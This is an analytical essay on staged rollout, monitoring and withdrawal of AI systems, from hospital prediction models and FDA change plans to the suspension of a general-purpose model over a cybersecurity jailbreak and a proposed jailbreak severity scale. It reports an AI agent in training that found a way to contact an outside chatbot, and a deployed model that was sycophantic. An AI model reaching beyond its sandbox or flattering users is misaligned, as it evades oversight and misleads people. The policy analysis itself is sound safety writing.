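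Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the effects of using and retraining predictive models in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), using records of about 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. After a single retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. A model for predicting deaths also did worse when the researchers trained it on records from after a model for predicting kidney injury had come into use. A hospital that runs several warning systems therefore can't protect one of them just by leaving it unchanged.

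The opposite error is also possible. If doctors stop treating a patient because software predicts that the patient will die, the death makes the prediction look right.

Recording which patients doctors treated and giving the model that information helps only if some similar patients went untreated. In the example, doctors treated every patient with high lactate, so the hospital has no record of what happens to such patients without treatment. It could withhold warnings for a random tenth of flagged patients, or 20 people. Few hospitals would accept this, because about ten of the 20 would deteriorate, eight of whom a warning would have spared, and the hospital would still know the untreated risk only to within about 22 percentage points.

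Phased fielding provides better data for retraining. Wards that are still waiting to use the software can run it in shadow mode, which hides its warnings from staff and so keeps them from affecting patients' outcomes. An operator that plans to retrain should save the records from these wards, because it can't collect more once every ward is using the software.

### Shadow mode and staggered rollout in hospitals

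*The silent trial - the bridge between bench-to-bedside clinical AI applications* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a shadow-mode trial, which doctors often call a silent trial, at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The hospital tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys have an obstruction. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random infant with an obstruction above a random infant without one. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 on new patients, the same as a coin toss.

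The researchers traced the failure to differences in the infants' ages, which kidney was obstructed, and image format. After they corrected for these, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. Doctors never saw the model's predictions, so no child's care had depended on the faulty version, but the trial also could not show whether the model would help doctors make better decisions.

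A staggered rollout can measure a system's effect on patients. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, introduced software that predicts when a patient on an ordinary ward will soon deteriorate. It started at different times in 19 Californian hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019. Nurses working remotely reviewed the alerts and contacted the ward if they judged that a patient needed help. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020), Escobar, Liu and colleagues compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold at a hospital with the system to 28,462 at hospitals that did not have it yet. After adjustment for other differences, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system (95% interval 10–22%).

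The comparison avoids the feedback problem because it measures deaths among similar patients rather than whether the warnings came true. A hospital can use the same design by introducing the software one department at a time, preferably in random order. If the most enthusiastic departments go first, their results may reflect their staff as much as the software. If every department starts on the same day, the hospital can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of a mild winter.

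### Epic's sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers had published a large test of it. Epic, which supplies medical records software to many American hospitals, sold the model as part of that software. Epic reported that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients developed sepsis.

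The hospital had already switched the alerts off by then. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that it did so in April 2020, when the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising spurious alerts. Switching the alerts off was the simplest response, and a good one here, because the hospital could not have retrained the model soon enough and its staff had no time for false alarms.

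In 2022 Epic overhauled its sepsis model, as STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

The change to antibiotic orders matters because doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on those orders partly repeats the doctor's judgement. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured this effect in Michigan patients from before the overhaul, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The model scored 0.87 on predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 on those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 on those made before the doctor's first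 order for a blood culture. An operator checking a warning system should therefore count only the warnings that come early enough to be useful.

Training the model locally should make it fit each hospital better. But each hospital then runs a slightly different model, so a good result at one is weaker evidence of how well the model will work at another, and each has to do its own monitoring.

### Getting changes approved in advance

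A company needs FDA authorisation before it can sell software that counts as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the company generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement discourages companies from retraining a model, even when it has drifted.

Congress created an alternative in 2022. A maker can now include a predetermined change control plan in its application, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

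- a description of each planned change, including whether it will reach every device or only some, and whether software will apply it automatically
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, with acceptance criteria
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but once the FDA has authorised a maker's plan, the maker has to follow it.

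The acceptance criteria are stage gates in the full sense because the maker sets them before it has any results. The maker should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, so that small declines don't add up unnoticed. If a new version fails its criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and keep that version off the market. The maker may test again if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan.

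The FDA illustrates this with software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The new version passes if it gives significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it catches, falls no more than a stated margin below the original's. In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker cannot advertise that ability without a new application, because the plan included no method for testing it.

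| Change | Does the maker need a new application? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on more data from the same kind of patient | No, if the plan covers it and the new version passes |
| Accepting images from another make of scanner | No, on the same conditions |
| A planned change tested by a different method from the one in the plan | Probably |
| A new intended use | Yes |
| A change to the plan itself | Generally yes |

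Selling a device with a significant change outside its plan can lead to seizure of the product or an injunction.

These plans control when a maker may release a new version, but they do much less to ensure that anyone acts when the current version's performance declines. A maker with an authorised plan doesn't have to use it, and can leave an old model in place while its accuracy falls. Under the guidance, makers should describe how they will monitor the device, but they need only consider, "if applicable", whether to set criteria for returning to an earlier version. A plan can therefore be complete without a performance threshold.

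The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception. A maker must have a medical AI system reassessed after a substantial modification, unless it defined the change during the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed that definition has to be. The EU's separate rules for medical devices have no such exception yet, but a proposed reform would add one. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that such plans cover only changes a maker can foresee when it applies, and that makers of innovative systems often can't foresee them. This limit is hard to avoid because regulators can't judge a test before someone has designed it.

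### A lung-scan reader and its pass marks

Most makers do not publish their acceptance criteria, but Imvaria, an American company, does. Its software, Fibresolve, reads chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that can otherwise require a surgical biopsy to confirm. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024, along with a change control plan.

The first version used only the scan. The second adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it reverts to the first version when those details are missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on data from the 300 patients in the original trial, 83 of whom had the disease. Some of the researchers work for Imvaria.

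The new version had to show sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%, each by more than chance could explain. It also had to be no more than ten percentage points worse than the first version on either measure, again allowing for chance.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
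| Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed because both intervals lie well above −10. The evidence that it is better is weaker. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

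The test was strict because it was small, even though its pass marks look low. A tool with 31% sensitivity would miss most patients with the disease, but with only 83 such patients in the test, version 2 had to identify at least 33 of them to beat 30% by more than chance (at the usual 5% level). Version 1 had identified 34, so version 2 could identify one fewer and still pass. With ten times as many patients, a sensitivity of 33% would have been enough, so a larger trial would have let a worse model pass. A maker can avoid this by setting the minimum near the performance it needs and choosing a test large enough to measure it.

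Using the same 300 patients for both versions makes the comparison more precise, because differences between groups of patients can't affect it. But a company that tested every new version on them would gradually learn what works for those 300 people, and the FDA asks makers in its guidance how they will prevent that. The patients entered the original registries and trials between 2005 and 2018, so the test also can't show whether the software has drifted since.

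Comparing a new version with an earlier one also doesn't reveal a weakness that both share. Among patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of the expected value, each version detected only 11.8% of those who had the disease.

### How many devices have plans, and who is watching

Few makers have used the option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on research that counted 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The public summaries for 72% of those plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment, and how the maker would notify users. The researchers could not say why so few companies applied. Some makers may prefer to leave a model unchanged, which requires no plan.

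Much less is known about how devices perform after sale. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. For nearly all the others, hospitals have no published patient outcomes to use as a baseline.

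The FDA's database of adverse events is poorly suited to finding drift. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after sale, points out that a gradual decline isn't an event that anyone has to report. The American Hospital Association (AHA) told the FDA that the reporting form offers only malfunction, injury and death as categories. It suggested adding fields for unstable algorithms and for differences between the training data and a hospital's own patients. These fields would help, but a doctor who sees one wrong answer still can't tell whether the error rate has risen, because that requires counting the correct answers too.

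ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates medical technology, has extended its confidential reporting network to AI. In an ECRI survey, 9% of respondents reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The AI tools respondents encountered most often were programs that write up consultation notes, so the figure is weak evidence about diagnostic devices.

### The FDA's work on real-world performance

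On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in use, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* acknowledges that many devices are tested mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. It asks what should trigger a closer look at a device and how hospitals and makers respond when performance falls. The agency stressed that it was not proposing any policy.

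Device makers argued against a general duty to monitor. Their trade association, AdvaMed, said that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance and that duplicate requirements could harm both safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reports. The hospital association wanted monitoring to depend on risk, ranging from periodic revalidation for some devices to continuous surveillance for others. The makers have a point about cost, since a tool that measures the heart on an ultrasound scan may not need as much scrutiny as one that decides who gets a biopsy. But their claim that current rules suffice is hard to reconcile with how little anyone knows about devices already in use.

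In August 2026 the FDA opened a second consultation, this one on devices that use generative AI. Its topics include monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells says in *AI as health care* that the agency's priorities for 2026 include new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance and final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general.

The FDA has also begun to pay for monitoring of how AI devices perform in practice, and ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it had won a contract for this work. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work at a conference in November. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he also urged hospitals to decide who has the authority to intervene before they introduce a tool. One person might have the authority to override a single result, another to suspend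 the tool across a unit, and a third to decide when it is safe to bring back.

ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards, according to Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027. If the 12 months start only then, the first full results will arrive in spring 2028. The market already has more than 1,600 authorised AI devices.

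## Withdrawing or restricting a general-purpose model

Withdrawing a general-purpose model takes away translation, tutoring, programming and thousands of other uses, most of which were working well, whereas switching off a hospital's sepsis alert removes only the alert. A company with a general-purpose model therefore needs narrower ways to intervene, and it will find it harder to decide when to use them.

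### Why limits are harder to set

The letter-sorting software in the earlier example did one job, and a doctor could tell whether it had done that job correctly. A general-purpose model does so many jobs that its overall failure rate means little. Suppose a model fails on 2% of ordinary requests and 20% of long programming tasks. If those programming tasks make up 10% of its traffic, the overall failure rate is 3.8%. If they grow to 30%, the rate rises to 7.4%. A limit of 5% would then force the company to intervene even though the model hasn't changed.

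Separate limits for each use would avoid this problem but produce more false alarms. The hospital's three-sigma chart gives a false alarm about once in 480 weeks, so a developer with 1,000 such charts would get about two a week. Many uses would also be too rare to measure.

Some of the worst harms occur when a model performs correctly. If a model finds a flaw in a program, its answer is equally correct whether the user repairs the flaw or exploits it, and the developer often can't tell which the user intends.

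Withdrawal is also costly. Let u be the share of sessions that involve a faulty use, L the average harm in each of those sessions, and B the average benefit of every other session. Withdrawing the whole model is better than leaving it alone when

u × L > (1 − u) × B

If a fault affects 1% of sessions, withdrawing the model does more good than harm only when the average harm in those sessions is more than 99 times the benefit of an ordinary session. Help with a biological weapon would easily cause that much harm, but most faults would not.

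### Capability thresholds and performance thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks avoid some of these difficulties by setting limits on what a model can do. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that these capability thresholds are hard to set for cyberattacks.

Developers mostly assess models against capability thresholds before release. A model reaches OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be that capable, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed it on 1 September, before the model's release.

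It is much harder to show through testing that a model has not crossed a capability threshold than to show that it has. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what people may get the model to do. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because the company could not rule that out.

A performance threshold concerns what the system does in use. Both kinds of threshold apply when a developer releases a dangerous model because it trusts the safeguards. Anthropic called the hacking skills of its Mythos models too dangerous for general release, then released Fable 5 with safeguards to block them. Such a release is justified only while the safeguards work, so the developer needs a performance threshold for them. That threshold could limit the share of known attack prompts that get through, or the severity of the worst unfixed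 bypass.

### The ladder of interventions

In 2023 researchers proposed that developers prepare "deployment corrections" for models that turn out to be dangerous after release. They borrowed the idea from incident response in cybersecurity, where teams plan and rehearse before an attack. They advised developers to keep control over access to their models, set up a team to plan corrections, and make sure their terms with customers allow them to intervene.

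A developer that hosts its own model has at least six ways to intervene. The speeds without a named case are rough estimates.

| Intervention | Speed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model's standing instructions | Hours; OpenAI did it overnight for GPT‑4o | Does little against deliberate misuse and can alter unrelated answers |
| Tighten a classifier | Hours to make it more sensitive, days or weeks to retrain it | Blocks more harmless requests |
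| Route some requests to a weaker model | Hours, if a classifier can already pick them out | Gives worse answers to honest users whose requests it catches |
| Restrict users | Minutes for a known account, much longer for a whole category of people | Shuts out legitimate users, while attackers may open new accounts |
| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day for GPT‑4o | Brings back the old version's faults and can break products built on the new one |
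| Suspend the model | Under five hours for Fable 5 after the government's order | Stops every use, including defensive ones |

The first three measures work only if the developer can describe the fault. To tighten a classifier, engineers need examples of what it should catch. Rollback and suspension don't require a diagnosis, so they suit a serious fault that nobody understands yet, although rollback doesn't help if the earlier version has the same weakness.

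A developer can restrict a model to certain users only if it knows who they are. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm's access to Mythos when the US government asked it to. In June 2026 the government barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it had to suspend the models for everyone.

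### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic told the US government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round the model's cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic.

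The report reached the government partly by accident. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials suggested that Jassy speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

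On 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw its models. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no details of the threat. An official told Axios that the two sides had already talked for hours that morning.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm. Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export even when that person is in the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. By about 10 pm Anthropic had shut off both models for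 everyone, but its older models stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fable 5 had been available to the public for less than four days before the 18-day interruption.

### The government's reasons and its critics

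Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, but officials explained some of their thinking to reporters. One told Axios that the government did not consider other companies' models a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Any model at that level would have to go through the administration so that officials could check whether the country's security agencies were ready.

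Officials also thought Anthropic had been careless. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would not have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to do either, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

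The government already distrusted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the company had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users after officials approved the original 111. One of the additions was a South Korean firm that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic had also fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that Sacks denied the order was connected to those disputes.

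Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. It said withdrawing models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

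Anthropic later tested its claim about other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and Anthropic reports that every model it tested could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion and that defenders need every AI model to be able to do this kind of work.

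Lawyers questioned the order's legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* traces it to a 2018 law that the Commerce Department has often used to restrict exports of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers. The department had never used this power so broadly. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because the law was not designed for AI systems that the public uses online. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

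Others thought Anthropic had invited the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that the bypass gave attackers very little. But officials did not have the full results on 12 June. They had a worrying report from a large technology company and reassurance from the company selling the model. A bypass discovered within days of launch also suggests there may be others. A short pause while independent experts checked the report would have been reasonable.

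The order is much harder to defend than a short pause. It included no reason and no test that Anthropic could pass to end it. It also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the model without its cybersecurity safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. The government may have had separate worries about who was using Mythos 5, but it could have asked Anthropic to remove those users. "Fix or withdraw" is also not much of a choice with a 90-minute deadline, because engineers can't train and test a new classifier in that time.

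Fable 5 already sent some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. As a less drastic option, Anthropic could in principle have sent nearly all programming and security requests there too while it investigated. Programmers would have had a worse product for a few weeks, but everyone else could have kept using the model. Developers could prepare an emergency setting like this before release and agree with the government when to use it.

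### What it took to bring Fable 5 back

The classifier that Anthropic trained for Fable 5's return blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also raises more false alarms on routine programming.

If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The classifier therefore works best alongside monitoring that detects repeated attempts and closes the account. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose, although some customers dislike this. Anthropic also says that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

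According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials had wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say that no developer knows how to build such safeguards. The government eventually settled for a fix for one bypass technique and a set of promises. The German broadcaster DW reported that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, to tell them about significant jailbreaks, and to supply staff and computing power for government testing.

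Neither side published a threshold for the model's return. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government suspended a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly. Other developers would learn little from this case about how strong their safeguards need to be.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

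Counting jailbreaks is a poor way to decide when to intervene, because the number depends on how hard people look for them. A company that pays researchers to find jailbreaks will discover more of them than a company that ignores the problem. Anthropic has instead proposed scoring the severity of each jailbreak. Its draft system uses four criteria and is being developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

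| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can already do the same thing | The model significantly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if they misuse it |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
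| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | It is already public |

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS‑0 (informational) to CJS‑4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is CJS‑0, whatever its other scores.

Adding the scores can hide an extreme result. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three criteria has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four, though the first could be far more dangerous. The draft partly deals with this by letting reviewers raise the level but not lower it. For example, they can raise it if the jailbreak has uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software.

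Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would now score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw.

This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds, but if one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models count as less severe because attackers can use that model instead. Each company could then accept a bypass because its competitors' models were no safer, even as the total danger grew. A separate limit on the harm a jailbroken model could do, regardless of what other tools attackers have, would guard against this.

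According to Anthropic's findings, the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension would score CJS‑0, because weaker models could do everything it unlocked. If the government had accepted the scale and the score beforehand, it would have had little reason to suspend the model. But Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and the government could have disagreed about the score. Capability gain is the hardest criterion to judge quickly because someone has to run the same test on other models. An agreed list of comparison models and an independent laboratory to test them would make the score more useful in an emergency.

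The scale also lacks most of the responses that would make it a performance threshold. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to cripple power grids, Anthropic promises to start introducing countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity, but it does not name a level at which it must suspend a model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates ordinary software flaws. Many organisations use those ratings to set repair deadlines, and AI developers could do the same with jailbreaks.

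A score also depends on someone reporting the jailbreak. Anthropic lets anyone report a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, though it doesn't pay for reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls this policy unusually transparent but notes that it doesn't cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes.

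### What developers have promised to do after release

The main safety frameworks set their clearest limits on capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches a "high" capability threshold before deploying it. A model that reaches a "critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers more of what happens after release. The company monitors use with classifiers, human reviewers and investigations, and has a plan for responding to incidents. It also records the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks might no longer hold. Such a condition could work as a performance threshold if OpenAI gave it a number and a required response, but the framework's sections on safety measures and incidents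 contain neither.

The framework covers risks of severe harm, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. These figures would be useless as a trigger for withdrawal, because the disaster would already have happened.

OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better defence against harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, than testing beforehand, though it describes its approach to that risk as exploratory. A performance threshold would be most valuable for this kind of risk, but it is hard to set because the company would have to distinguish propaganda from ordinary political writing.

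Anthropic once made a firmer commitment, in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. If a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, the company would first take interim measures, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for certain subjects. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the capability threshold. The policy required this response, but the trigger was a judgement about the model's abilities, not a measurement of its performance in use. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with procedures for outside review.

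Google DeepMind looks for dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle", so it could find after release that a model had crossed a threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the April 2026 version, welcomes its stricter security standard but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Google (2026) also describes continuously monitoring its products through usage logs, feedback and social media to detect misuse and make improvements, but it sets no limits for the results.

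### What European law adds

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must monitor their most capable models after release. If they no longer consider a model's risks acceptable, they must act, which can mean restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Under the code, each company defines its own risk levels, which should be measurable where possible and are mostly based on capabilities.

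The code's firmest numerical requirements are reporting deadlines. A company has two days to send a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days if someone died. A sample framework by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, likewise sets reporting times by severity. These deadlines require companies to tell regulators about a disaster quickly, but not to change or withdraw the model within any set time.

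The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and its AI Office can hold talks with the developer first. This procedure is closer to the legal process Anthropic asked for in June than an unexplained letter is, but the Act doesn't specify a measurement that would trigger the procedure.

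The Act sets stricter duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but these duties don't apply yet. Providers will have to collect data on such a system's performance throughout its life, and correct, withdraw, disable or recall it if it doesn't comply. Each provider will have to work out what drop in performance counts as a breach.

### A fixed rule for unreleased models

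OpenAI has a rule with a clear trigger and a required response, but it applies to the company's own research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that monitors models during training and testing and alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

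Under OpenAI's rule, uncertainty is enough to stop a system once an alert has sounded, whereas an ordinary performance threshold lets the system keep running until someone has evidence that it is doing badly. This protection takes a lot of computing power, since the monitoring uses about 20% as much as the work being monitored.

A response can still be slow, as it was on 20 September, when an AI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, the pause came about two hours late. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it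 investigated. It now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

For released models, OpenAI relies on classifiers, later investigations and the model's own training. A false alarm in research delays a few projects, while suspending a public product could interrupt work for hundreds of millions of people. That is a good reason not to shut down a whole product after 30 minutes of uncertainty, but a much weaker reason to avoid pausing a single account, or sending one kind of request to a weaker model, while someone investigates.

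## Does phased fielding reduce risk?

Developers and regulators use stages because they expect an early one to limit harm or to teach them something that changes what happens later. The argument that stages reduce risk has five premises:

1. Some serious faults appear only when people use a system.
2. Early use resembles later use.
3. Faults show up in what the developer measures, soon enough to matter.
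4. Harm in the early stages is small and reversible.
5. The developer will stop when the evidence says it should.

Suppose each of the last four premises holds for 80% of the serious faults that testing misses, independently of the others. All four would then hold for only 41% of those faults (0.8^4), and the rest could still do their full harm. If each premise held for 95% of the faults, all four would hold for 81%.

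The argument compares releasing a system in stages with releasing it to everyone at once. It doesn't show that the developer should release the system at all, and much of the disagreement between OpenAI and its critics is about whether to release.

### Some serious faults appear only in use

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its own staff a model trained to work on long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured. Its persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted, a problem that tests made of short tasks could hardly have revealed. A monitor that checks only whether each action is allowed can also miss this problem, so OpenAI now also asks "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

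Often, though, a fault appears only in use because nobody wrote a test for it. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o for some time before the April 2025 update. The company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI did not yet require new versions to take a test for it. A developer that leaves such faults for users to find shifts the work of testing onto them.

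The weaker premise that some faults get past the tests a developer actually runs still holds. No developer can think of every test, and failures in use are a good guide to which ones are missing. OpenAI built new tests from the failures of its long-task model and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in production. This is a company's account of its own product, but the benefit it describes would be hard to get any other way. That benefit justifies only enough use to reveal the faults, perhaps by a few hundred employees for a month.

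### Early use resembles later use

People who want to misuse a system can wait. A fraudster has little reason to try a new method while the developer is watching a thousand accounts and can easily change the product, and would do better to wait until there are a hundred million. If the developer chooses trustworthy people to go first, the early users are even less like the later ones.

Some harms also appear only at scale. If 1% of job applicants use a model to write their cover letters, they may do a little better than the rest, and nothing at that stage would look like harm. If everyone uses it, employers can no longer learn anything from a cover letter, and applicants who write well lose their advantage.

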